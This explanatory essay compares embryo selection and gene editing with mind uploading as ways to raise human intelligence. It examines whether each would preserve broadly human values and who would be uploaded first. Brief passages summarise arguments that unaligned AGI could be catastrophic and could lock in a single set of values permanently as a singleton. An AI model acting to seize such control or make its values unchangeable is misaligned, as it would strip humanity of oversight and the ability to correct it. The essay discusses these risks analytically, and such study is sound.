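# Whose values carry forward: genetic enhancement compared with mind uploading

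## Embryo selection and mind uploading as two routes to a smarter humanity

Embryo selection and mind uploading are two proposed ways of raising human intelligence. In embryo selection, a couple creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads the DNA of each, and a doctor implants the one with the preferred genetic prediction. Uploading, or whole brain emulation, would mean scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. Companies already sell embryo selection, but nobody has uploaded any brain, even a mouse's.

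Embryo selection is the mildest form of genetic enhancement, which also includes editing heritable DNA to raise a child's abilities, above all intelligence. Genetic enhancement and mind uploading both begin with human beings, so their advocates hope they could produce more capable minds that still have human values. A person's values are the things they care about for their own sake and use to judge actions and outcomes. How far that hope is justified depends partly on how the two technologies work.

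### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection starts as ordinary IVF. Hormones ripen several eggs at once, a doctor collects them, and a laboratory fertilises them. After five or six days, an embryologist removes a few cells from the outer layer of each surviving embryo, which will become the placenta, and freezes the embryo while a laboratory analyses the DNA. Clinics have long used this biopsy to look for missing chromosomes or a mutation that runs in the family.

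No single gene plays that role for intelligence. Thousands of variants each have a tiny effect, and a polygenic score adds them up. Researchers first compare the DNA of a very large group of people with their test results, and estimate for each variant how much one extra copy goes with a higher or lower result. That estimate is the variant's weight, β. A new genome's score is then

S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

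where each x is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) that the genome contains. The intelligence model of Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, uses about seven million variants, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026).

The weights can mislead because a variant that is common in well-off families will be associated with high test results even if it does nothing in the brain, since money and good schools also raise results. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains how to check for this by testing the score on pairs of siblings. Siblings share parents and usually a home, so a score that still predicts which of them does better probably reflects an effect of the DNA itself. The test matters a great deal for embryo selection because a couple's embryos are siblings too.

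Nucleus tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a British research database. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the score accounted for about 19 percent of the differences between siblings in cognitive ability, after correcting for the test's unreliability. The rest comes from genetic effects outside the score, upbringing and chance. The "IQ" measure was a single test of verbal and numerical reasoning.

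Finally, the company ranks the embryos, the couple picks one, and the clinic transfers it. The process adds no DNA that the parents lack, which limits the gain. Nucleus's own white paper puts it at about seven IQ points for the best of ten embryos over an average one.

### What companies sell in 2026

Nucleus released its current set of models in September 2026. MeteoWeb counts thirty-five, covering conditions and traits including breast cancer, schizophrenia, Alzheimer's disease, height, hair colour, baldness and IQ. One customer told CBS News that she had paid roughly $10,000, mainly in the hope of a healthy baby (*A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*). In *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*, a competitor, Herasight, describes validated scores for seventeen diseases and warns that customers cannot interpret results from companies that do not test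 their scores properly.

A week before the September release, the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The two sides may be partly addressing different questions, since a score can raise the average result across many couples' choices and still often miss the brightest embryo in a given batch. But parents buy a prediction about one batch, so the watchdog's complaint is the one that bears on what the advertisements promise them. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main US professional body for fertility doctors, went further in December 2025, concluding that clinics should not yet use polygenic embryo screening at all. Nucleus began scoring embryos only in 2025, so its first customers' children are still infants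 and nobody can have measured their intelligence.

### Editing, and selection over laboratory generations

Editing would remove the limit of choosing among the parents' own embryos. The older tool, CRISPR–Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to rejoin them, which human embryos do badly. When Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University tried CRISPR on embryos about ten years ago, it mostly failed, and the embryos lost large pieces of chromosomes or whole ones. Newer base editors cut only one strand and change a single DNA letter.

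Egli's team, with Štěpán Jeřábek as first author, compared the methods in a study that *Nature* published on 9 September 2026. The researchers edited fertilised eggs at PCSK9, a gene linked to cholesterol, and at two genes involved in making haemoglobin, then followed the embryos for six or seven days. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) reports that in some experiments every cell of the embryo had the intended change. Other embryos had changes at unintended sites or became mosaics, with different DNA in different cells. Large deletions still occurred, though less often than with CRISPR. Some embryos stopped developing when the editor's messenger RNA reached high levels. Embryos could develop normally when the editor was delivered as a finished protein, according to *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA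 repair* (2026), a release from IOCB Prague, the Czech institute that helped make the proteins. Both Egli and Jeřábek say the method is not ready for clinics.

These edits changed a handful of sites. Raising intelligence noticeably would probably take hundreds of edits, because each variant has such a small effect, and each extra edit adds to the risk of damage.

Nobody is openly attempting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The only known precedent came from the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and then spent three years in prison. US law forbids the practice, but Undark (2026) reported that three American start-ups were considering it in 2025. Two have since closed. Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025, according to a WIRED article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of the field, and Manhattan Genomics shut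 in March 2026. The third, Preventive, has raised almost $30 million, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. According to a KQED broadcast, its founder, Lucas Harrington, has said that it will not bring a baby to term until preclinical research shows the method is safe.

Manhattan Genomics' co-founder, Cathy Tie, now runs Origin Genomics, which tests gene-editing tools on embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) quotes her denying any interest in enhancement. It also quotes Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley who believes that companies in this field are really in the business of improving babies. Whatever the founders intend, a safe way to correct a disease gene would also provide much of the technology needed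 for enhancement.

Selection over laboratory generations uses meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, which shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes and gives each new cell half of the chromosomes. A laboratory would induce meiosis in cultured cells, read the DNA of the products, combine the best-scoring ones into new cells and repeat the process, passing through several generations without a birth. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former AI alignment researcher who now promotes human intelligence amplification, describes this method in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, along with mass editing and chromosome selection, which would assemble a genome from the best available copy of each chromosome. He guesses, very roughly, that repeated selection could cost $100,000 and take a few months per genome, and could add more than 50 IQ points.

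Scientists cannot yet make human cells go through meiosis in culture reliably enough for this procedure. They also do not know how to give the final cell the right epigenomic state, the pattern of chemical marks on DNA that governs which genes a cell uses. Eggs and sperm acquire a special pattern as they form, and without it an embryo will not develop healthily. Benson-Tilsen regards this epigenomic problem as the main bottleneck. His figures are estimates from simulations, and nobody has performed the procedure.

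### Copying a brain into a computer

An upload would begin by preserving the brain, usually at or after the moment of death. Chemicals fix its structure in place, and cooling keeps it stable. With present methods, a machine then cuts the tissue into slices thousands of times thinner than a sheet of card, and an electron microscope photographs each one. This destroys the original but leaves a record of the brain's state at the time of scanning, which a computer could in principle start again later.

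Translation turns the images into a model. Software traces every neuron through the stack, finds the synapses where neurons connect, and must then infer from their shape and chemistry how strongly each synapse acts and how each cell responds. Finally, a computer runs the model, calculating how each neuron's activity affects its neighbours over time, and simulates some substitute for a body and surroundings. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom outlined these steps of scanning, translation and simulation in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation.

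Scanning has advanced furthest. John White and colleagues published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium completed the map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

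Simulation lags behind. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a simplified electrical model of the whole fly brain from its wiring, and it correctly predicted which neurons respond to taste and set off feeding. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled part of the fly's visual system. The wiring did not reveal how strongly the cells act on one another, so they estimated those strengths by training the model to detect motion. The trained model's activity resembled recordings from real flies. However, neither model learns from experience as a fly does.

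That gap would matter far more in a person. Benson-Tilsen observes that neuroscientists partly understand what happens in a neuron within a second, but understand very little about processes that take longer than about five seconds, on which learning and sustained thought depend. An emulation without those processes might pass for its original in a short exchange but be unable to form a new memory. Human recordings also seem unlikely to fill the gaps. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* considers it likely that physical and ethical constraints will always prevent researchers from recording a human brain's activity cell by cell. Researchers would have to extrapolate from animals or let training supply the missing parts, and errors there could alter what the upload cares about.

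### The proposal to improve humans first

The comparison between these technologies comes mostly from people who worry about artificial intelligence. Kian Sadeghi, Nucleus's founder, used the link between AI and human enhancement to sell embryo scores ("AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too"), but others had already built a strategy on it. These strategists expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across intellectual work in general, to be catastrophic unless someone solves the alignment problem, which is how to make such a system reliably pursue what humans want. They doubt that people can solve it at their present level of ability.

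In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that researchers a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might learn to tell when a clever-looking solution will not work. They argue that an AI able to do the same job would already be dangerous, and its makers could not check its answer. Humans, they write, "come 'pre-aligned' in a way that AIs don't", since an enhanced person would have much the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a team of enhanced geniuses might try to seize power, and they want slow enhancement, visibly altruistic candidates and well-designed institutions.

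One appeal of mind uploading is that a faithful copy of a decent person would presumably remain decent. Unlike a child, an upload could also run on faster hardware, copy itself and inspect its own workings. Benson-Tilsen nonetheless ranks uploading below germline engineering, which changes heritable DNA, partly because emulation builds a mind from scratch and could distort its values in the process, while a genetically enhanced child still grows an ordinary human brain.

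Greater intelligence might make things worse if many of the additional geniuses worked on building AGI. Benson-Tilsen addresses this objection in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification). He argues that good outcomes are harder to reach than disasters and require more understanding, so added intelligence should help careful people more than reckless ones. Few people believe that making humanity less intelligent would make it safer, and it would be a coincidence if today's level were exactly the best. He admits that this is not proof. His argument is weakest in assuming that the gains will spread widely. If only a small group has access, the same reasoning implies that the group will be better able to evade everyone else's rules.

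### Whether enhancement would come too late

A child selected as an embryo in 2026 will be twenty-one in about 2048, and few people do important research at that age. An upload of a forty-year-old physicist would start with the physicist's knowledge and experience. This head start of about twenty years only matters if uploading takes less than twenty years longer to develop than strong genetic enhancement, and Benson-Tilsen expects uploading to arrive later.

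He largely accepts the objection about AI, conceding that genetic enhancement is almost useless against the dangers of AGI if AGI comes within fifteen years. But he argues that nobody should be so sure of the date. Suppose AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, given that it has not already arrived. It then has an even chance of arriving within fourteen years, but the probability that it takes longer than forty years is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent, and the probability that it takes longer than fifty is about 8 percent. If enhanced people would make the world safe in fifty years, bringing that forward to forty removes about five percentage points of risk. If the annual chance of AGI is 10 percent, the reduction is still about one point.

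The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the rate. At 20 percent a year, the gain shrinks to roughly a hundredth of a point. Benson-Tilsen defends the lower rates by arguing that AI systems learned most of their skills by imitating human work and still lack much of the general reasoning behind it, though each original discovery by an AI system weakens that argument.

He also replies that adult methods, such as brain implants or editing the cells of a grown brain, would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but researchers do not know which changes would make an adult much smarter. Each trial could also take months or years to produce one data point, whereas researchers working on genetic enhancement can learn from the existing population. He adds that a pause in AI development would need something to wait for, which could be a generation of more capable researchers.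 If Anyone Builds It agrees, stating that enhancement cannot be run as a race alongside AI development and makes sense only after a halt. The timing objection therefore rules out enhancement as a substitute for restraining AI, but not as a use of the time that restraint would provide.

### Whether brain emulation would speed up AI

One objection specific to uploading is that the research could hasten the AI it is meant to forestall. A working upload requires accurate models of many features of the brain, including the different cell types, the learning rules and the slow chemical changes inside neurons. Laboratories will develop these piecemeal, and they may have an accurate model of, say, how the cortex learns years before anyone can emulate a whole person. AI developers could use such a model without any of the parts that make a human being kind or cautious. Using training to fill gaps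 in the model would make this worse, since it is much easier to train for competence than for resemblance to one individual. On this argument, emulation research does harm until it has almost completely succeeded.

One reply to the concern that uploading research could speed up dangerous AI is to copy brains without trying to understand them, and to publish nothing about how they work. But the tools that copy a whole brain can copy a piece of cortex much earlier, and such a large project would struggle to keep its methods secret. Leaving out the learning processes would be safer, but the resulting emulation could not learn. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2023 that mapping the brain's wiring nonetheless looks good on balance for reducing AI risk. Neuroscience has given AI developers rather little so far. Critics answer that this is because emulation has barely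 progressed, which is plausible but makes their objection hard to test before the danger exists.

Genetic enhancement avoids this hazard because a polygenic score ranks genomes by the abilities they tend to be associated with and gives an engineer almost no information about how to build a brain.

The claim that humans come already aligned is about people in general, but either route would begin with particular people. In embryo selection, parents able to pay for IVF and a genetic test would choose an embryo, and the child would spend twenty years acquiring values from family, school and the surrounding culture. Uploading would start with the values of one adult who had agreed to a scan.

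## What it means to preserve broadly human values

People who say that genetic enhancement or mind uploading would preserve human values may mean quite different things. A perfect scan of one adult would preserve only that adult's values, while a generation of enhanced children from a hundred countries would take some of their values from millions of parents but reproduce no parent's values exactly.

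### Fidelity, breadth and openness to revision

Values are things a person cares about for their own sake, so they do not include factual beliefs. Two parents may care equally about their child's health and still disagree about a vaccine because they believe different things about what it does. Passing wishes, such as wanting a cigarette, are not values either. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, define values as desirable goals that apply across situations, guide people's lives and vary in importance. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* stresses that this importance is relative. Hardly anyone opposes honesty or safety, so people's values differ mainly in which one they put first when two conflict.

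Fidelity is how closely the heirs' values match those of the people they came from, and breadth is how much of the range of human values the heirs hold. A perfect copy of one Finnish engineer would have complete fidelity but almost no breadth. Breadth can also exist without much fidelity. If every government paid for embryo selection, the resulting children would together hold a great variety of values, though many would reject their parents' values.

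Openness to revision is how far the heirs can still question and change the values they inherited. Ten thousand uploads of people chosen by lot from the whole world would have both fidelity and breadth, but no openness if their software prevented their priorities from ever changing. The enhanced children of one rich family, brought up to argue about everything, would have plenty of openness but little breadth.

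A narrower range of values may nonetheless reduce openness to moral change. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, in which he warns that a world with only one value system would put much less pressure on those values to change. Few people in such a world would have a reason to dissent, even if nobody forbade it. MacAskill wants institutions that keep a plurality of values and leave room for moral progress.

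### How much people agree

The narrowness of a single upload's values would matter less if people everywhere cared about much the same things, and to a surprising extent they do. Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, developed a questionnaire that sorts values into ten types. Benevolence is care for people close to oneself, and includes loyalty and helpfulness. Universalism extends that care to everyone, and includes equality and social justice. Self-direction includes freedom and creativity, and power includes wealth and authority. The other six are security, conformity, tradition, achievement, hedonism and stimulation. Respondents rate how important 56 or 57 items are as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance").

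Schwartz and Bardi first studied samples from 13 countries that resembled the general population. On average, people rated benevolence highest, followed by self-direction and universalism, which tied, and they rated power lowest, just below tradition. The researchers then correlated each sample's ratings with the average of the other samples. The mean correlation was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match, and the lowest, for Chile, was 0.80. About 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and 19,000 students in 54 ranked the values similarly, with mean correlations of 0.90 and 0.91.

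Schwartz and Bardi respond to the objection that people might only claim to value kindness above money. They report that answers to the questionnaire correlate with behaviour, such as voting, choice of occupation and cooperation, in countries from Brazil to China. This is good evidence that a person who rates power unusually high also acts differently from other people, but weaker evidence that the average person really puts loyalty before wealth.

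Some of the national samples were also narrow. Shanghai factory workers represented China, and employed white people in the town of Midrand represented South Africa. The white South Africans matched the worldwide ordering best of any sample, with a correlation of 0.97, while black African teachers and students matched it worst. These teachers and students put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight. African countries' average correlation with the worldwide ordering was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students, but their correlations with one another were 0.92 and 0.94. Schwartz and Bardi acknowledge that some of the African answers were unreliable, but random error would not make the countries agree so closely. People in this region, which has more than a billion inhabitants, appear to order their priorities differently from the worldwide pattern.

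National averages also hide disagreement between individuals and between groups. The worldwide averages for teachers and students had a correlation of 0.93, but the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten types of value. Teachers gave more weight to security, tradition and conformity, while students gave more weight to pleasure, excitement and independence.

Most variation in values lies within countries. According to *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018), country of origin explains on average only 2 to 12 percent of the differences between individuals' values. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) found more consensus than disagreement on priorities with each of three questionnaires, which covered 67, 19 and 62 countries. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for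 a value that people within a culture share and that distinguishes their culture from others, which fits the African results. *A New Way to Look at the Data* compares groups by country, religion, income, age, sex and education on 22 variables, and reports an average overlap of 93 percent between two groups' answers. However, small differences on many questions can add up, so two groups may overlap heavily on each question but be easy to tell apart when all the questions are taken together.

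Religion and sex divide countries much more. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, analysed the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs and attitudes, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. For each question they calculated

share between countries = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

where V_between is the variance of the country averages and V_within is the variance among people in the same country. The share averaged 31 percent for questions about sexuality and 26 percent for religion. It was 17 percent for both corruption and migration and 9 percent for science and technology, while the importance of family hardly varied between countries at all. Even on sexuality, people differed more from their compatriots than countries differed from one another. The pattern held when the researchers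 compared towns, regions or broad cultural zones instead of countries. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev have found that countries' values grew further apart between 1981 and 2022, according to Scimex's *Are the world's cultures growing apart?*

These results don't necessarily conflict with Schwartz's, because his questionnaire measures abstract values, while the World Values Survey covers many concrete matters. Hanel and colleagues give the example of Turkey, where people value equality as much as other Europeans do but support gender equality less strongly. In most other European countries, people who care more about equality in general also care more about gender equality, but in Turkey the association is slightly negative.

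Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people at universities in Brazil, India and Britain to describe situations in which particular values mattered. The typical situations differed between the countries, though they also varied a lot within each one. In a second study, 677 participants could usually match the described behaviour to the right value, even when only people in another country had mentioned it. The participants were mostly well-off students, and the researchers struggled to interpret some of the Indian answers, so the size of the differences is uncertain. But the studies support the idea that people can share an ideal and understand one another's examples of it, yet think of different behaviour when they hear its name.

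Laws and institutions have to settle concrete questions, such as whom people may marry and what schools teach about God. A small group that agreed with the whole world about benevolence could still disagree with most people on these questions.

### What a small group would miss

Suppose an organisation wanted the first uploads to represent humanity and chose people at random from the whole population. If 5 percent of people, about 400 million, hold some view, a group of ten has about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of including no one who holds it, and a group of a hundred has about a 0.6 percent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰). It takes 59 random draws to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one person who holds the view, and 299 if only 1 percent of people hold it.

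A panel can include a view without giving it influence, because one dissenter can lose every majority vote. The panel's average opinion matters too, and chance also affects that. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between an individual's opinion and the average. The typical random error in the average of a panel of n people is 1/√n standard deviations, which is 0.32 for ten people and 0.10 for a hundred.

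All this assumes random selection, but uploads would presumably be volunteers, whose values may differ from those of the whole population. Adding more volunteers does not reduce this selection bias. Suppose that people willing to undergo a scan value novelty half a standard deviation more than everyone else. A larger panel gives a more accurate estimate of what volunteers value, but their average is still half a standard deviation from humanity's. With n volunteers, the typical total error is √(0.5² + 1/n) standard deviations.

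| People in the panel | Chance that a random panel misses a view held by 5 percent | Typical error of a random panel's average (standard deviations) | Typical error if volunteers differ by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The average of a thousand such volunteers would be about as far from humanity's average as the average of four people picked at random. Selection can also leave out rare views. If people who hold the 5 percent view were a tenth as likely as others to volunteer, they would make up only about 0.5 percent of volunteers. A panel of a hundred volunteers would then miss them 59 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as a random panel of ten.

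World Values Survey figures give a rough idea of how unrepresentative uploads would be if they all came from one country. On religious questions, 26 percent of the variation lies between countries, so a typical country's average is about √0.26, or 0.51, standard deviations from the average of all countries. Recruiting more people from that country would not reduce this gap. On science and technology, the gap is only about 0.30 standard deviations. Although most disagreement lies within countries, a panel of compatriots could still be far from the rest of the world on religion.

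Psychologists have the same problem with their research subjects. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) point out that samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, mostly the United States, dominate psychological data. They used the World Values Survey to measure other societies' cultural distance from the United States and from China. Such measurements show how unusual a sample is, but they do not make it more representative.

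Organisers could remove some of the bias by setting quotas for nationality, religion, age and sex, but quotas cannot easily remove the bias that comes from willingness to be scanned. If a religious community regards brain scanning as a desecration of the dead, its quota will go to the few members who disagree, and they may well differ from the others on much else. Genetic enhancement has a similar problem, since parents would also choose whether to take part.

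### Drift, lock-in and ordinary changes of mind

Values also change after someone has passed them on. Value drift is change that the people undergoing it, or their predecessors, would not endorse if they knew the relevant facts and considered them without pressure or manipulation. A man who grows up believing that members of some minority are dishonest, then works with them for ten years and comes to care about them as friends, has probably not drifted, because he would have agreed with the change had he known at twenty what he knew at thirty. A doctor who enters medicine to help the sick and after twenty years cares mainly about her income has probably drifted, unless her younger self would have found the change reasonable on hearing about the mortgage and the exhaustion.

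On a strict view, only changes like the man's can be improvements, because he kept his underlying concern for decent people and corrected a mistaken belief about who was decent. Any change in what someone cares about for its own sake would be a loss, judged by their original values. This view seems too strict. New parents often become devoted to one particular child in a way that does not follow from anything they previously believed, and many of them hoped this would happen. People also rarely know which of their values are basic and which they hold as a means to something else.

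The test would be too easy to pass if we asked only the people whose values have changed, because they judge the change by their new values. A committed cult member, for example, will normally approve of having joined. Asking their predecessors as well is hard for a different reason. An eighteenth-century slave trader would have condemned the modern view of his trade, but the definition depends on what he would have thought after hearing from the people he sold, with no money at stake. Nobody can find that out, so whether a change counts as drift will often be a matter of judgement.

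Small changes can also add up to one that the people at the start would reject. If each generation kept nine-tenths of its parents' priorities and its parents approved of the changes, only about 35 percent of the original priorities would remain after ten generations (0.9¹⁰). The first generation might be appalled by the result. If so, the whole sequence would count as drift, because the first generation is among the predecessors, even if no generation objected to its own children's priorities.

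Lock-in occurs when one set of values governs for a very long time and nobody can change it any longer. EA Forum's *Value lock-in* applies the term to the values that determine the long-term future of all life originating on Earth. Physicist Jess Riedel ties it to a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. *What is lock-in?* reports his view that an artificial general intelligence in that position would lock in its values if they never changed.

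*What is lock-in?* also quotes a looser definition, under which a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. This definition would include values that are merely popular. People may well still rank benevolence among their most important values in a thousand years, but it isn't locked in if anyone remains free to argue against it and win converts.

No government or church has ever achieved permanent control over values, and rulers who tried have had to rely on successors who might disagree with them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argue that artificial general intelligence would remove this obstacle. They think it could perfectly preserve detailed specifications of almost any values, and run institutions that pursued them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*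 lists the creation of institutions enforced by such systems among the events fairly likely to happen within our lifetimes. Nobody can yet test these arguments about technical feasibility, but they explain why some writers treat lock-in as a practical concern.

Lock-in can also follow drift. A group of people or uploads might gradually come to want something their predecessors would have hated, and then make that preference permanent. Their values would then be neither faithful to the original group's nor open to change.

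### A single upload who wants to serve everyone

A hard case for these definitions is an upload who sincerely wants to serve everyone's values, not just her own. Suppose she is the only upload and was copied perfectly. She has high fidelity because the original woman valued impartiality and the copy kept that value.

It is less obvious how broad her values are. She can want a Ugandan farmer's life to go well by his own standards without sharing those standards. Her idea of his priorities is a factual belief, which may be wrong. People misjudge even those nearest to them, as the title of *The perception of family, city, and country values is often biased* (2018) indicates. But a conscientious upload could ask people, read surveys and correct her mistakes. She might do better than ten randomly chosen uploads who each pursued their own values. A view held by 5 percent of humanity would be missing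 from such a group about 60 percent of the time, but she could look it up.

The upload could not settle conflicts with information alone. Suppose a farmer's daughter wants to leave the family's religion. Her parents put conformity first, as most people around them do, while she puts self-direction first. Both sides may say they value benevolence, and each may think it requires the other to give way. The upload could let the majority decide, weigh each person's wishes by their strength, or protect individual choice whatever the majority thinks. Even if she put the choice of method to a vote, she would have to decide who votes and how to count the votes. She would have to make some of these decisions with her own values, which on questions of religion and family would probably reflect the place where she grew up.

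A lot therefore depends on whether people can overrule her. If they can, humanity's range of values survives in the people themselves, and she is like a well-meaning civil servant. Otherwise, everyone else's values count only as long as one mind keeps wanting to serve them. In a large and varied group, when some members stop caring about outsiders, others can still care and object, but she has no colleagues to notice if she stops caring. It therefore seems better to measure breadth by the values that people hold and can act on, and a lone impartial upload has very little breadth by that measure. This narrowness would do little harm while billions of other people kept their own influence, but the harm would grow as she and any copies of her made a larger share of decisions.

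## Who would be uploaded first

The first people uploaded would not be a random sample, and even a random panel would need dozens of members before it was likely to include any given minority view. The scan would probably kill the volunteer, and early scans would be extremely expensive. The scientists involved would have a strong claim to go first, and employers would want copies of their best workers. These pressures favour different kinds of people, from dying patients to brilliant engineers, but most of them would live in rich countries and trust new technology with their lives.

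### A fatal and expensive procedure

Present scanning methods destroy the brain, so the first volunteers would have to be dead or willing to die. That favours people with little life left. It also favours people who live where assisted dying is legal, because brain tissue starts to break down within minutes of the heart stopping and a team would want to preserve it under controlled conditions.

In 2018 the American start-up Nectome proposed to preserve the brains of terminally ill patients in California by pumping chemicals into them under general anaesthetic. MIT Technology Review reported that twenty-five people had paid a $10,000 deposit to join its waiting list. One was Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, who was then 32 and ran Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Nectome.

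Beliefs about identity would also affect who volunteers. Some people think they would survive the scan because an exact copy of their mind would be them. Others think the scan would kill them and create a stranger with their memories. A dying patient who is unsure might take the chance, but a healthy forty-year-old would probably need to be confident that the copy would be the same person. Nearly all healthy volunteers would therefore share one view on a question that divides philosophers and religions.

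Cost would narrow the group further. Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) imaged one cubic millimetre of human cortex, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so scanning one at that resolution would produce about 1.7 million petabytes. At first only a government or a very large company could pay for this, and it would expect a say in whose brain was scanned. Scanning would presumably become cheaper, but by the time other people could afford it, the first uploads would have been running for some time.

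The researchers might also choose themselves. Scientists have often tried risky procedures on their own bodies, sometimes because they thought it wrong to ask a stranger to go first. Ambition can lead to the same choice. Craig Venter, whose company Celera raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project, revealed in 2002 that most of the DNA Celera had sequenced was his own.

Ethics committees could make the first uploads even less representative by trying to protect volunteers. The geneticist George Church founded the Personal Genome Project at Harvard, which publishes volunteers' DNA alongside their medical information. Harvard's review board wanted the first ten participants to understand genetics at about the level of a master's degree, so that they could appreciate the risks. This guaranteed an unusual group, which included Church himself and the psychologist Steven Pinker. A committee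 would presumably demand at least as much understanding from someone agreeing to a fatal scan.

### Employers and the most productive minds

In *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book about an economy of uploads ("ems", short for emulations), the economist Robin Hanson expects employers to have the most influence over who is uploaded first. He points out that a company could train one upload for a job and then copy it a million times. Today the second-best lawyer in a city earns a good living because the best one has limited time. If the best lawyer could work in a million places at once, few clients would want anyone else. Hanson thinks uploads could become cheap within perhaps a century and would then displace humans in most jobs.

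*Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, reports that he predicts a few hundred human brains, perhaps as many as a thousand, would be enough to supply these workers for the whole economy. He expects most to come from the most productive people on the planet. Each would found a clan of copies, possibly billions or even trillions strong. Hanson believes a thousand originals would provide all the variation in values and productivity that such an economy needed.

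An economy may need much less variety than humanity contains. A thousand people picked for productivity could lack views that a random thousand would include, and they could also lean the same way on many questions. Selection this strict can make a faint tendency conspicuous. Suppose that productivity follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that a trait rises in a straight line with it. The selected group's average on that trait then differs from everyone else's by

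shift = r × i

standard deviations, where r is the correlation between the trait and productivity, and i is how far above average the group is in productivity itself. The most productive thousand out of eight billion people would have an i of about 5.3. A correlation of only 0.1, which an employer would hardly notice in an ordinary workforce, would therefore put the group about half a standard deviation from average on that trait. Nobody knows whether the bell curve holds so far from the middle, so the figure is only a guide. But a trait need not matter much to employers for their choices to change how common it is.

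Bryan Caplan, another economist, disputes Hanson's account of what employers would look for. In a critique on Econlib (2016), he asks why they would not mainly copy the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. If they did, he argues, most of Hanson's detailed picture would be roughly backward.

One possible answer to Caplan is that many valuable jobs require initiative and a willingness to say that the boss is wrong. Companies today put up with difficult surgeons and programmers because they are good. But with eight billion people to choose from, an employer might not have to choose between talent and docility. If the two were unrelated, about 800,000 people would be in the top 1 percent for both. Even if only one in ten thousand of them agreed to a scan, that would leave eighty. Caplan's version may pass on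 a narrower range of values, since it removes the people most likely to object to their instructions.

Hanson's forecast also requires uploads to become cheap before other kinds of AI can do the same work for less. That looks less likely than it did in 2016. If AI systems took most jobs first, employers would have little reason to pay for scans, and mainly scientists, wealthy enthusiasts and the dying would decide who was uploaded first.

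### Whether uploading would attract callous people

Some writers on AI safety fear that the volunteers would be worse people than average, because a mind that could run fast and copy itself would appeal to anyone who wanted power over others. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) credit this prediction to Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, among others, and test it in *The dark path to eternal life*.

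They recruited 1,043 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 1,007 native English speakers after removing careless or hurried responses. Participants filled in a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism, three unpleasant personality traits. Machiavellianism is a calculating, manipulative pursuit of one's own interests, measured with items such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way". Psychopathy in this questionnaire includes impulsiveness and vengefulness. Participants also completed a measure of disgust and judged twelve moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. A high score on the dilemmas meant a utilitarian willingness to harm one person to save several.

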